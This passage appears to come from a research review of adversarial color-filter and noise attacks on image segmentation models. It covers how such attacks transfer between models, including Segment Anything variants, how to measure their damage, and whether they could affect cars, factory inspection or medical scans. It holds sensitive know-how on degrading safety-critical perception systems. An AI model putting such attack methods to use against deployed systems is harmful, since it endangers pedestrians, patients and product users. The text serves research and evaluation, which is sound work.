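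Adversarial noise can make whole people disappear from a map or appear in it, so errors shaped like objects are not a reliable sign of a filter attack. A filter may still produce them more often than noise does when neither attack has a target map. To test this, one could run both attacks on the same model and photos with the same loss, adjust the noise limit until the two mIoU scores match, and then compare the number of separate wrong regions and the share of objects that change class as a whole.

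### Why a filter's errors might follow objects

A difference is plausible because a color curve keeps a patch of uniform color uniform and preserves most edges. If the model still detects the outline of a bus but the new color makes "bus" less likely everywhere inside it, the whole region could change class. The 2020 version of the AdvCF study attributes the patterns to this color uniformity, but the final version drops the explanation. No published experiment tests it, so it is an inference.

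One weakness of this explanation is that few objects have only one color. The curve would change a pedestrian's dark coat, blue jeans and pale face differently, so if color alone decided the label, the errors would follow pieces of clothing rather than whole people. For the whole person to vanish, the network has to combine information from across the body. Segmentation networks do this over large areas, and many compute labels on a coarse grid before enlarging them, which favors large, smooth errors under any attack. The shape of the errors may therefore come partly from the network rather than the filter.

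### How much segmentation relies on color

If models barely used color, a color filter would have to work mainly by changing brightness and contrast. In *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation*, Mütze, Grabowsky and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network can learn from only part of the information in a photo. They removed hue and saturation by converting photos to gray, and texture by smoothing colors along edges but not across them. To remove shape, they cut patches from each class, stitched them into mosaics and used these to fill random cells. To test color alone, they restricted the network to one pixel at a time.

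A separate network was trained from scratch on each version, then tested on the original photos, or on gray copies if it was trained without color. The table gives the mIoU on Cityscapes for two designs, a small DeepLab-v3 and the newer SegFormer.

| Information available in training | DeepLab-v3 | SegFormer |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 65.2% | 66.4% |
| Everything except hue and saturation | 64.2% | 64.5% |
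| Shape and color | 42.2% | 50.5% |
| Shape and gray level | 27.9% | 39.0% |
| Texture and color | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| Outlines only | 13.4% | 11.3% |
| Color of a single pixel | 11.3% | Not tested |

Training and testing on gray images lowered DeepLab-v3's score by only 1 point. On Pascal Context, which labels photos from the Pascal VOC collection in more detail, the drop was less than 0.1 points. Color mattered much more when texture was missing, adding 14 points to DeepLab-v3's score on Cityscapes.

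Most of those 14 points seem to come from the mismatch between smoothed training photos and ordinary test photos. When Mütze and colleagues smoothed the test photos too, color added only 3.5 points (48.5% versus 45.0%). The network trained on outlines rose from 13.4% to 55.8% when it was tested on outlines too. Color may therefore help most when a photo looks unlike the training data. A strongly filtered photo also looks unlike the training data, but its color is misleading.

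The experiments also show that shape matters most near the borders between classes. On Cityscapes, the network trained on shape and color correctly labeled 88.6% of pixels inside regions and 56.5% of those within four pixels of another class. The network trained on texture and color correctly labeled 75.1% and 37.2%, and did best on classes that cover large areas, such as road, buildings and vegetation. A color curve leaves most shapes in place, so it may change labels inside regions more than it moves their outlines, but nobody has measured this.

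These results show what a network can learn, but a finished network may use something different. A model trained on color photos can come to depend on color even if it could have learned the task from grayscale photos. Chaurakoti and Kar (2026), in *Perturbation-Aware Diffusion-Guided Hybrid Segmentation for Robust and Annotation-Efficient Plant Stress Phenotyping*, tested a finished model that marks diseased areas on plants. The model combines DeepLabV3+, a successor to DeepLab-v3, with a second network that refines the initial map.

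Of the 18 image changes tested, conversion to gray did the most damage, lowering the mIoU by 0.26, from 0.71 to 0.45. Fog, the next worst, lowered it by 0.08. If the score averages two classes, diseased and not diseased, a map that marks no disease would also score 0.45 on images where a tenth of the pixels are diseased. The model may therefore have missed most of the disease in the gray photos.

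After Chaurakoti and Kar retrained the model on altered images chosen using this ranking, its score on gray photos rose to 0.64, compared with 0.72 on ordinary ones. Much of the original loss therefore came from a dependence on color that training could reduce. Plant disease often shows up as discoloration, so gray conversion would probably do less harm to a model that looks for cars.

The study doesn't show that a color curve would be as harmful as gray conversion. Converting to gray mixes the three color channels, which AdvCF cannot do because it applies a separate curve to each channel. The closest changes in the study are the gamma shifts, which apply one smooth curve to all channels and lowered the score by at most 0.006. Brightness and contrast shifts lowered it by at most 0.012. The model depended heavily on color but was little affected by these ordinary tonal edits. The study did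 not test an optimized filter attack, which can give each channel a different curve and search for the most harmful combination.

### Diagnosing a map, with an invented example

To find out how often a filter causes each kind of error, a tester needs three maps for every photo: the true labels, the model's prediction before the attack and its prediction afterwards. The attack's damage consists of the pixels that the model labelled correctly before the attack and incorrectly afterwards. The tester can then examine this damage by class and region, at the outlines, and in the classes that matter for safety.

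The following invented street scene has 10,000 pixels: 5,000 of road, 2,500 of building, 1,000 of trees, 800 of car, 500 of truck and 200 of person. It contains two cars, one truck and two pedestrians. The model labels every pixel of the unfiltered photo correctly, and the tester tries two filters on the photo.

With filter A, the model labels the larger pedestrian as road, part of a blank wall as a person, and the smaller car as a truck. With filter B, it labels all the trees as building and 700 building pixels as trees. Everything else stays correct.

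#### The confusion table

A confusion table shows how many pixels of each true class received each label. For filter A, it looks like this:

| True class | Road | Building | Tree | Car | Truck | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | **5,000** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Building | 0 | **2,440** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Tree | 0 | 0 | **1,000** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 0 | **500** | 300 | 0 |
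| Truck | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **500** | 0 |
| Person | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **80** |

The IoU for person is 80 / (200 + 140 − 80), or 31%. It is 62.5% for car and truck, about 98% for road and building, and 100% for trees, so the mean IoU is 75.2%. Filter B reduces the IoU for trees to zero and for building to 51%, leaves the other four classes at 100%, and gives the same mean.

The same table can measure the three AdvCF patterns. Let $O$ be the object classes (car, truck and person) and $S$ the surrounding ones (road, building and tree). With the pixel counts $n_{ij}$ from the IoU formula,

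$$\text{missed} = \sum_{i \in O,\, j \in S} n_{ij}, \qquad \text{invented} = \sum_{i \in S,\, j \in O} n_{ij}, \qquad \text{wrong class} = \sum_{\substack{i, j \in O \\ i \neq j}} n_{ij}$$

Filter A causes 120 missed pixels, 60 invented ones and 300 in the wrong object class. Filter B causes none of these errors, because all 1,700 of its errors swap one kind of surroundings for another. On Pascal VOC, $S$ contains only the background class, so the three sums would cover every error. Zhao and colleagues released their code, so anyone could compute these sums for all 1,449 photos in their test.

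#### Missed and invented regions

The tester has to look at objects because pixel totals can't show whether 120 missed pixels are one pedestrian or thin strips from twenty. One workable rule is to count an object as missed if fewer than half of its pixels keep an object label, and as misclassified if most of its pixels take another object's label. A predicted region counts as invented if it overlaps no real object. The tester should set a minimum size in advance so that isolated pixels don't count as objects. By this rule, filter A hides one of two pedestrians, invents another and misclassifies one of three vehicles.

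Invented objects need a separate count because some metrics almost ignore them. *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (2023) recommends that a per-image score leave out any class that appears only in the prediction, so the wrong pixels count only against their true class. This keeps a few stray pixels from ruining the score, and the paper argues that missed objects should matter more in safety-critical settings.

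But suppose the invented scene had road in place of its pedestrians, and the filter's only effect was to add the false person on the wall. The map's mIoU would be 99.5% under this rule, or 82.9% if the false class were scored as zero. Neither figure shows that the error might make a car brake for someone who isn't there.

#### Errors at the outlines

*BoundMatch* (2025) notes that mIoU is insensitive to errors at object contours and adds two other scores. Boundary IoU measures overlap only in a narrow band around the outlines. Boundary F1 combines precision $P_b$, the share of the predicted outline that lies close to a true one, with recall $R_b$, the share of the true outline that the model finds:

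$$\mathrm{BF1} = \frac{2 P_b R_b}{P_b + R_b}$$

mIoU is less sensitive to boundary errors on large objects than on small ones. If the model trims one pixel from every side of the building, and the building is 50 by 50 pixels, its IoU is still 92%. The same error on a pedestrian 6 pixels wide and 20 tall leaves 72 of 120 pixels, an IoU of 60%. Chaurakoti and Kar compute Boundary F1 with a tolerance of one pixel, so both trimmed outlines would count as correct. Even with that tolerance, their plant model scored only 22% on unaltered photos, so a low score after an attack means little without the score from before it.

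A tester can also compare outlines while ignoring class names. The outline of the misclassified car in filter A's map would then match perfectly, although all its pixels have the wrong label. The missed pedestrian would have no outline. So if the outlines match closely but many labels are wrong, objects have probably changed class.

*Boundary IoU* (2021) lists other errors to look for: regions that are too large or too small, rough or oversimplified outlines, shifted objects and holes. A color filter doesn't move pixels, so if every object has shifted the same way, the tester should check the code that resizes or saves the images.

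#### Damage that matters for safety

The last step is to calculate what share of the errors the attack causes involves classes that matter for the model's use, such as people and vehicles for a car. An error should count if either its true class or its predicted class is one of these, so that false obstacles are included.

| Measure | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| mIoU | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| Pixel accuracy | 95.2% | 83.0% |
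| Pedestrians missed | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Pedestrians invented | 1 | 0 |
| Vehicles in the wrong class | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wrong pixels involving people or vehicles | 480 of 480 | 0 of 1,700 |

Filter A hides a pedestrian on the road, while filter B only makes the model confuse trees with buildings. But mIoU doesn't distinguish between the two filters, and pixel accuracy drops less under filter A.

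The safety share depends on which classes are on the list. Most of filter A's wrong pixels come from labeling a car as a truck, which may hardly affect how another car should drive. If the list contains only people, filter A's share falls from 100% to 37.5%. The tester should choose the list before running the attack and report the number of missed people alongside the share, because a large but harmless error elsewhere in the map can make the share small even when the model misses a pedestrian.

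## Whether a filter made on one model fools another

An attacker without access to the target model's weights has to make the filter on another model, the source, and rely on it transferring to the target. Whether it transfers depends on what the two models have in common, so a good test changes one thing at a time. To test transfer between segmentation models, the tester makes the filter on one design, such as PSPNet, and scores it on another design trained on the same photos. To test transfer between datasets, the tester keeps the design and changes the training photos. To test transfer between tasks, the tester uses a source model that does a different job, such as classifying whole images. The score is the target's mIoU ratio in all three tests.

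AdvCF's segmentation results cover only transfer between models, with ratios of 44% to 77%. Researchers have tested noise more widely.

### Noise across designs, training photos and tasks

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, tested transfer with their attack DAG. DAG picks a wrong class for each pixel, then changes the image to raise that class's score and lower the correct class's score. It ignores pixels that the model already gets wrong.

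They made noise on a fully convolutional network (FCN) with the classifier VGG16 as its backbone. (The backbone is the part of a segmentation model that comes from a classifier.) They then applied the noise to other models:

| Target | mIoU, original | mIoU, attacked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same FCN | 65.5% | 4.1% | 6% |
| FCN with VGG16, larger training set | 67.1% | 16.4% | 24% |
| Early DeepLab with VGG16 | 70.7% | 45.2% | 64% |
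| FCN with AlexNet | 48.0% | 46.2% | 96% |
| Early DeepLab with ResNet-101 | 76.1% | 74.0% | 97% |

The noise did serious damage only to models with the same backbone as the model it was made on. This may be partly because the noise was so faint, typically changing pixel values by less than one level out of 255.

The two FCNs with VGG16 are a weak test of transfer between datasets, because their training sets of 9,610 and 10,582 photos probably overlap. Xie and colleagues ran a cleaner test on object detectors, using two copies of one design trained on separate sets of Pascal VOC photos. Noise made on the first copy lowered the second's detection score from 56.0% to 25.4%, and noise made on the second lowered the first's from 58.7% to 30.4%. Training on different photos therefore gave limited protection. Transfer from Pascal VOC to Cityscapes would be a harder test, because both the photos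 and the classes change.

Noise transferred better between models that shared a backbone than between models that shared a task. Noise made on a detector with a VGG16 backbone lowered the mIoU of the FCN with VGG16 from 54.9% to 43.1%. Noise made on the FCN with AlexNet, which does the same task as the target, lowered it only to 54.1%.

This gives some hope of attacking a segmentation model through a classifier, because models with the same backbone often start from the same pretrained classifier. But a detector has to locate objects, so it resembles a segmentation model more than an ordinary classifier does.

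### Why noise fails to transfer

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), whose group later developed SegPGD, looked for the cause in *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer*. They used stronger noise, limited to about 8 out of 255, and varied the number of iterations. On models with a ResNet backbone, the noise began to overfit after about five iterations, meaning that further steps made it less effective on other models. On an FCN with VGG16, it had not overfitted even after 10,000 iterations.

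Transfer from the FCN was still incomplete, so overfitting could not be the whole explanation. Gu and colleagues attribute the rest to scale. Segmentation models recognize objects at several sizes, and each design does this differently, so noise fitted to one may not work at the scales another uses. Resizing the attacked image weakened the noise even on the model it was made on. A PSPNet with ResNet-50 scored 2.2% mIoU on the attacked images at full size, 56.1% at 75% of that size, and 64.0% at half size.

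Their remedy, dynamic scaling, resizes the image and its label map by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5 at every iteration. The noise then has to work at many sizes, and the attack can run for 1,000 iterations without overfitting. The table gives the mIoU on Pascal VOC for noise made on PSPNet with ResNet-50. The fixed-size attack used five iterations, close to the number at which it transferred best.

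| Target | Original | Fixed size | Dynamic scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLab-v3, ResNet-50 | 78.2% | 6.6% | 2.6% |
| PSPNet, ResNet-101 | 79.1% | 37.1% | 16.1% |
| DeepLab-v3, ResNet-101 | 80.6% | 39.0% | 18.6% |
| FCN, VGG16 | 69.1% | 44.2% | 20.0% |

The backbone mattered here too. The fixed-size noise nearly destroyed the predictions of a DeepLab-v3 with the same ResNet-50 backbone, while a PSPNet with a deeper backbone kept almost half its mIoU.

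### Methods borrowed from classifiers, and later ones

*Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adapts several methods that help attacks transfer between classifiers. One adds momentum, so each step also follows the direction of earlier steps. Another randomly resizes and pads the image, and a third smooths the gradient with a blur.

Noise made on DeepLab-v3 with ResNet-50 was tested on DeepLabV3+ with ResNet-101, which scored about 78% on the original photos. Ordinary PGD noise lowered that score to 42%, momentum to 26%, and all three methods together to 20%. DAG, with its fainter noise, lowered it only to 63%.

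Some of the gain from momentum comes from stronger noise. All the attacks could change pixel values by up to 8 levels out of 255, but the paper's image-quality scores imply a typical change of about 2.6 levels for PGD and 5.8 for momentum. Adding the other two methods improved transfer further without making the noise stronger.

*TranSegPGD* (Jia, Gu and colleagues, 2023) instead changes the weight of each pixel in the loss. It first emphasizes the pixels that the model still classifies correctly. It then emphasizes those whose predicted probabilities have moved furthest from the original ones, on the theory that such pixels transfer better. The improvement was small. With noise made on PSPNet with ResNet-50, the mIoU of PSPNet with ResNet-101 was 36.9% under PGD, 36.8% under SegPGD and 34.6% under TranSegPGD.

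In the same test, SegPGD cut the source model's remaining mIoU from 4.6% to 2.1% but had almost no effect on transfer. A loss that makes a filter more damaging to the model it was made on may therefore do little to make it more damaging to other models.

Jia and colleagues also tested two transformer models, SegFormer and Segmenter, and both were harder to fool. Their method combined with momentum lowered the score of PSPNet with ResNet-101 to 26.4%, SegFormer to 42.6% and Segmenter to 53.8%, from original scores of 77% to 79%.

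Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SegTrans*, start from the idea that a segmentation model uses context to correct local errors. For example, a person on a bicycle makes the bicycle easier to recognize. Their attack divides the photo into 16 cells, keeps a random rectangle in each and blacks out the rest. Each iteration uses five of these masked copies, so the noise has to work without the full scene.

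With noise made on an FCN with ResNet-50, SegTrans lowered the mIoU of DeepLabV3+ with ResNet-101 by 62.6 points, from 75.6% to 13.0%. PGD lowered it by 37.9 points, and EBAD, which combines several source models, by 49.9. The noise limit was again the same, but judging by the image-quality scores, the typical change was about 7.5 levels for SegTrans and 3.3 for EBAD, so it is unclear how much of SegTrans's advantage comes from the masks.

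Song and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that the choice of source model has little effect. The same DeepLabV3+ lost 25 to 38 points when the source had a small MobileNet backbone, 58 to 63 when it had ResNet-50, and at least 59 when it had ResNet-101.

### Should a filter transfer better than noise?

There are good reasons to expect it. A color filter has only 192 settings, which gives it less room to fit the details of one model. Resizing should hardly affect it either. If $F$ is the filter and $R$ shrinks the image, then

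$$R(F(x)) \approx F(R(x))$$

because shrinking averages neighboring pixels, and in a patch of similar colors it makes little difference whether the averaging comes before or after the color change. The two sides differ mainly at edges. So the scale problem that Gu and colleagues found for noise should be much smaller for a filter.

The effect of noise also depends on its exact spatial arrangement. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of their noise, the damage disappeared. A color curve has no spatial arrangement, and it changes color and contrast, which most vision models use in some way.

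The segmentation results don't support this. In the tests by Jia and colleagues, DeepLab-v3 with ResNet-50 kept 6% of its mIoU under PGD noise made on PSPNet with the same backbone, while the ResNet-101 versions of PSPNet and DeepLab-v3 kept 47% and 48%. For the same combinations of designs, models attacked with AdvCF kept 48% to 75%. Sharing a backbone also gave the filter no visible advantage, since filters made on PSPNet with ResNet-50 transferred equally poorly to both DeepLab-v3 models.

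The comparison is rough because the two studies used different trained copies of the models, and nobody matched the filter's strength to the noise's. If the models in the AdvCF study came from different pretrained classifiers, that could also explain why the shared backbone didn't help. But these numbers are not evidence that filters transfer better than noise.

AdvCF's results on classifiers are more detailed. Zhao and colleagues made filters on each of five classifiers and tested them on the other four. The table gives the share of photos on which each target failed.

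| Target | Filter made on the target | Filters made on the other four |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 99.5% | 62.1–71.0% |
| ResNet50 | 96.8% | 35.8–46.8% |
| VGG19 | 95.7% | 26.6–34.7% |
| DenseNet121 | 94.9% | 23.7–33.1% |
| Inception-V3 | 88.7% | 15.5–17.2% |

In black-box tests, filters made on one model fooled another 37% of the time on average, with rates from 15.5% to 71.0%. The rate depended mostly on the target model. Filters fooled Inception-V3 about 16% of the time no matter which model they were made on, and AlexNet at least 62% of the time.

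The source model may matter this little simply because some networks tolerate strong recoloring and others don't. If the attack were finding weaknesses that particular pairs of models share, the source should matter more. ColorFool's results fit the first explanation, since the images it made on Inception-V3 fooled AlexNet more often (69.6% of photos) than Inception-V3 itself. AlexNet isn't equally weak against every attack. I-FGSM noise made on Inception-V3 fooled it on only 30.1% of photos.

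Black-box success also depends on the task. It ranged from 38.3% to 79.1% on four classifiers that recognize scenes, such as rooms and streets. Zhao and colleagues suggest that scene classifiers are less confident because different scenes contain many of the same things.

Because Zhao and colleagues matched the attacks on black-box success, their results can't show whether filters or noise transfer better between classifiers. Testing that would require comparing attacks that are equally effective against the source model.

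### From a classifier to a segmentation model

The AdvCF study doesn't show whether a filter made on a classifier works unchanged on a segmentation model, and neither do the noise studies. Gu and colleagues measured transfer among classifiers and among segmentation models, but not between the two groups, and Xie and colleagues started from detectors rather than classifiers.

The experiment would need few resources. For each Pascal VOC validation photo, the tester could run AdvCF on the ResNet-50 classifier from which a PSPNet began its training, with the usual 64 pieces and $\epsilon = 16$. The tester can use the classifier's prediction on the original photo as the label to attack, so it doesn't matter that the classifier and the PSPNet have different classes. Classifiers usually take small images, but the tester can apply the finished curves to the full-size photo before giving it to the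 PSPNet.

The attack should run for all 100 iterations instead of stopping when the label changes. Otherwise, a photo that the classifier nearly misclassified without a filter would get a very mild one. The tester should also score every photo, including those where the attack failed to change the classifier's label, because leaving them out would keep only the photos that are easiest to attack.

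As in any filter test, the essential control is to swap the curves between photos, which separates the effect of a good fit from that of strong recoloring. The same control, with filters made directly on the PSPNet, shows how much a good fit can achieve:

$$\text{share of fit that transfers} = \frac{m^{\mathrm{cls}}_{\mathrm{swapped}} - m^{\mathrm{cls}}_{\mathrm{own}}}{m^{\mathrm{seg}}_{\mathrm{swapped}} - m^{\mathrm{seg}}_{\mathrm{own}}}$$

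Each $m$ is the PSPNet's mIoU, "cls" and "seg" name the kind of model the filter came from, and "own" means that each photo gets its own curves. Suppose classifier-made filters leave an mIoU of 60% when swapped between photos and 54% when matched to their own, while PSPNet-made filters leave 55% and 25%. Matching then lowers mIoU by 6 points for the classifier-made filters and 30 for the PSPNet-made ones, so a fifth of the effect of matching transfers. If the first drop were zero, the classifier would have contributed nothing beyond strong recoloring.

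Three more comparisons would help explain the result:

- **A different backbone.** Running the same filters on a SegFormer would show whether transfer depends on the shared ResNet-50.
- **Another segmentation model as the source.** Filters made on DeepLab-v3 would show how much is lost by changing the task as well as the model.
- **Noise from the same classifier.** Testing it at several limits would show whether a filter crosses between tasks any better.

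The tester should repeat the calculation on random resamples of the photos, since a difference of a few points could be due to chance. A clear difference between matched and swapped curves on several segmentation models would support the claim that classifier filters transfer. The evidence would support only a narrower claim if the filter succeeded just once, on a PSPNet built from the same classifier.

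### Segment Anything and its successors

Transfer matters more for promptable models because many products can build on one public model. Segment Anything has a large image encoder, which turns the photo into features, and two small parts that process the user's prompt and draw the mask. Developers who adapt it to a new use, such as medical scans, typically fine-tune the encoder and train the small parts from scratch.

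Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, attack these adapted versions using only the public model. The attacker doesn't know the new task or its training data. The basic approach is to find noise that moves the public encoder's features as far as possible from their original values:

$$\max_{\delta} \; \lVert f(x+\delta) - f(x) \rVert \quad \text{with} \quad \max_i |\delta_i| \leq \varepsilon$$

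where $f$ is the encoder. Fine-tuning changes the encoder, so the best direction on the public model is no longer the best on the adapted one. Xia and colleagues therefore start from a noise pattern that works on many photos, and vary the gradients at random during the search to imitate the effect of fine-tuning.

A filter attack could use the same objective, optimizing the curve settings instead of $\delta$. It could also target the backbone of an ordinary classifier, which might transfer to segmentation better than targeting the classifier's final label.

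Noise made on one version of Segment Anything can also fool others. He and colleagues show examples in which noise made on the smallest encoder, with 86 million parameters, fooled versions with 307 and 632 million, but they give no scores. Jia and colleagues transferred noise from a PSPNet to Segment Anything and found that their pixel weighting increased the damage.

SAM2 added video, with a memory that carries information from one frame to the next. SAM3 added text prompts: a user can type "bicycle" and get a mask for every bicycle in the image. Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, attack SAM3 with one noise pattern for all photos and prompts. SAM3 scores each candidate mask $i$ as

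$$s_i = \sigma(\ell_i)\,\sigma(p)$$

where $\sigma$ converts a raw score to a probability, $\ell_i$ is the score for that candidate, and $p$ is the score for whether the requested object is in the photo at all. A low $p$ suppresses every mask at once. The attack lowers these combined scores, distorts the remaining masks and moves the encoder's features away from their original values. Moving the features contributed most.

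Wang and colleagues optimized the pattern on 100 photos, with a limit of 8 out of 255, and tested it on five datasets. Mask average precision, which measures how well a model finds and outlines each object, fell from 59.4% to 18.7%. At a limit of 4, it fell only to 56.7%. They also used earlier attack methods to optimize patterns on SAM3 under the same conditions. A universal attack designed for SAM2 reduced precision only to 56.8%, but the method of Xia and colleagues reduced it to 21.8%, so much of the damage was possible without an objective designed for SAM3.

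The finished pattern also worked on SAM3.1 without further optimization, lowering average precision from 45.8% to 13.7%. Both models kept about 30% of their original score, so the attack was about as effective on SAM3.1 as on the model it was made on. But the two models are closely related and work in the same way, so this is an easier test than trying the pattern on an unrelated design.

Wang and colleagues added the pattern to the opening frames of 15-frame video clips and scored SAM3 only on the clean frames that followed. Attacking the first frame lowered average precision on the other 14 by 4.0 points. Attacking the first 14 lowered it by 10.4 points on the last frame, apparently because SAM3's memory carried the errors forward.

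All these attacks on Segment Anything, SAM2 and SAM3 use noise, so they don't show that a color filter would transfer the same way. A direct test would replace the noise pattern with one set of color curves for all photos, optimize the curves on SAM3, and apply them unchanged to SAM3.1 and to video.

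## What an attacker needs and whether people would notice

A segmentation map, unlike a classifier's single label, can be wrong in one place and right everywhere else, and other software may act on the wrong part. According to *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025), automated vehicles use the labels to avoid pedestrians and other vehicles and to obey traffic rules. A filter that moves the edge of the road by half a meter or removes one pedestrian from the map could leave a map that looks fine at a glance and passes simple checks, such as whether the scene contains a normal amount of road and sky.

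### What a wrong map can do

Most tests of attacks on driving models show errors in the model's output, not in the car's behavior. *Adversarial Manhole* (2024), for example, used patches that look like manhole covers to fool segmentation and depth models in a physical simulation.

*Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) describes natural-looking changes to road scenes that fool a model that maps road boundaries. It also tests these images on VAD, a separate model that plans a car's path from camera images. Images meant to add false boundaries moved the planned path by about 0.45 m on average. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m of room on each side, so it would lose about half of that room on one side if the whole shift were sideways. Noise and patch attacks moved the path about as far.

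A perception error doesn't always change what the car does. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested earlier attacks that hide objects from a car's detector. In a complete driving loop, none caused a collision or a traffic violation until they were redesigned for the whole system. But *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites road patches that made a lane-centering system leave its lane before a driver could react. None of these attacks used a color curve, and AdvCF's segmentation results come from internet photos, so the danger of a color filter to a car has been argued but not demonstrated.

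In factories, software can take measurements directly from the segmentation map. *Sample-Centric Multi-Task Learning for Detection and Segmentation of Industrial Surface Defects* (2025) lists measuring defects, adding up their area and planning repairs as uses for such maps. Suppose a factory rejects any part with more than 2 mm² of scratches. If a filter hides a third of a 2.4 mm² scratch, the software measures 1.6 mm² and accepts the part, even though the map still shows a scratch in the right place.

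*Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (2023) describes noise attacks on inspection models, using cases from Philips and the Portuguese manufacturer Iber-Oleff, but those models were classifiers. The nearest evidence on color comes from Stangl and colleagues, who used hue shifts to make defect maps worse. They measured the effect on the maps but not whether a faulty part would have passed inspection.

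Medical segmentation has more direct evidence, although it all comes from noise attacks. *Robustifying deep networks for image segmentation* (2019) reports attacks on a brain-tumor model, measured with the Dice score. This score is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their sizes. I-FGSM noise lowered it by 47.5% for the whole tumor and by 65.6% for the enhancing tumor, one of the regions the model outlines separately.

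Attackers can also choose the false outline. *Impact of Adversarial Examples on Deep Learning Models for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (2019) shows convincing false shapes for the optic disc in the eye and for skin lesions. In *Adversarial Heart Attack* (2021), a network outlined heart symbols in chest X-rays. Even a small shift in an outline can matter. If the edge of a round lesion 10 mm wide moves outward by 1 mm on all sides, its measured area increases by 44%, which a doctor might mistake for real growth.

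*Adversarial Heart Attack* warns that dishonest organizations or individuals could manipulate diagnoses this way, but the experiments show only wrong segmentation maps, not harm to patients. A color filter would also have less color to change in X-rays and brain scans, which are gray, than in photos of skin or the retina.

### The file, the camera's processing or the lens

Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, survey 94 physical attacks and distinguish them from digital ones. A digital attacker can change the image data itself. A physical attacker controls only things outside the system, which they consider the more realistic assumption. AdvCF is a digital attack. Getting a similar effect on a working camera requires control of at least one of three things:

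| What the attacker controls | Possible filter | Closest published test |
|---|---|---|
| The image file | Any color curve, fitted to each image | AdvCF, on segmentation |
| The camera's processing | One curve for all frames, or a new one for each | No test of a harmful color curve |
| The lens | A fixed tint | Color film, on classifiers |

Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, review attacks on car cameras along the whole path from the scene to the software that analyzes the image. They rated 38 attacks using ISO 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. Impact $I$ and feasibility $F$ each get 1 to 4 points, and their product, scaled and rounded, gives a risk level from 1 to 5:

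$$R = \max\left(1,\; \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{5 \cdot I \cdot F}{16}\right)\right)$$

An attack with the most severe impact gets a 5 if it is easy to carry out, but only a 1 if it is very hard.

Of the 38 attacks, 32 start in the physical world and five start in the software that receives the finished image. Kühr and colleagues found that attacks on processed images tend to do more damage but are often less feasible, because the attacker first has to break into another part of the system. One attack feeds false image data into the connection between the camera and the processor. It could have a major impact, but it got the lowest risk level because it requires special hardware, several experts and physical access.

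The image signal processor, which turns raw sensor data into a picture, is the natural place for a harmful color curve because it already corrects color and tone. An attacker who could change its settings would have to load the curve only once. The review lists four attacks on this component, but they work differently. Three exploit image scaling, and the fourth hides information that affects only particular processors.

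Some car cameras also record less color than ordinary ones because their sensors have clear elements in place of some colored ones. This would probably limit the effect of a color filter.

Kühr and colleagues also ran their own experiment, on object detection rather than segmentation. They placed a laser rangefinder below a stop sign and aimed it at a camera 10 m away. The detector missed the sign until they turned on high dynamic range, which combines several exposures.

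#### One filter for a whole video

AdvCF's search takes 12 seconds per photo, which is about 360 times too slow for live video at 30 frames per second. Processing photos in batches is faster, but live frames arrive one by one. A newer GPU and fewer iterations would speed up the search, but segmentation models usually take larger images than classifiers do, which would slow it down.

An attacker could instead compute one filter in advance and apply it to every image. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* notes that the universal noise of Metzen and colleagues makes real-time attacks possible. A universal color filter would be even easier to apply, since three curves for 256 intensity levels are a table of 768 numbers. But nobody has tested how much a single set of curves reduces a segmentation model's accuracy across many images.

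A filter made for one frame might also work on the next few. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) argues that noise made for one image fails on images taken from other angles or in different light. A color curve has no spatial pattern to misalign as the camera moves, so a change of angle should matter less, but a change of light could still defeat it. Switching to a new curve for every frame could make the colors flicker, which would be easy to notice.

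#### Color film over the lens

In *Adversarial Color Film*, Hu and Shi (2022) put a printed, translucent film in front of the camera. They chose its color and strength with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines the best candidates and makes random changes. The algorithm needs only the classifier's confidence in the correct label, not its gradients.

In a digital simulation, the films fooled ResNet50 on 95.9% of 1,000 photos. With printed films and an iPhone 6s, the attack succeeded on 80.8% of 26 indoor images and 86.7% of 105 outdoor ones. All the tests used image classifiers, and Hu and Shi leave segmentation to future work.

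The algorithm chose the simulated films separately for each photo, but a film stuck to a car's camera would have to work for every scene. In a test closer to that situation, they digitally applied 27 fixed colors to 50,000 photos at medium strength. The worst color, magenta, lowered ResNet50's accuracy by 37 percentage points, to 49%, so a tint can seriously reduce a classifier's accuracy without being fitted to each image.

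A film can't reproduce an AdvCF filter, because a film changes each color channel roughly linearly, while AdvCF can adjust each channel along a curve made of 64 pieces. AdvCF's scores therefore don't show how a film would affect segmentation.

*Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving* (2024) and *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describe other attacks at the lens, which target depth estimation. In the first, an extra lens in front of the camera caused average distance errors of 11% or 30%, depending on the type of lens.

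### Do filtered images look suspicious?

Zhao and colleagues describe AdvCF images as "non-suspicious," but their user study tested which attacked images people would find more acceptable to share on social media, not whether the images looked suspicious. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw each original photo above two attacked versions and chose between them. The study used 222 photos for which AdvCF, ColorFool, ReColorAdv and cAdv had all fooled at least one classifier that wasn't used to make the attacked images. The results include ten judgments per photo for each pair of attacks, from the workers who did best on control questions.

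The table gives the percentage of times that workers chose the attack in the row over the one in the column.
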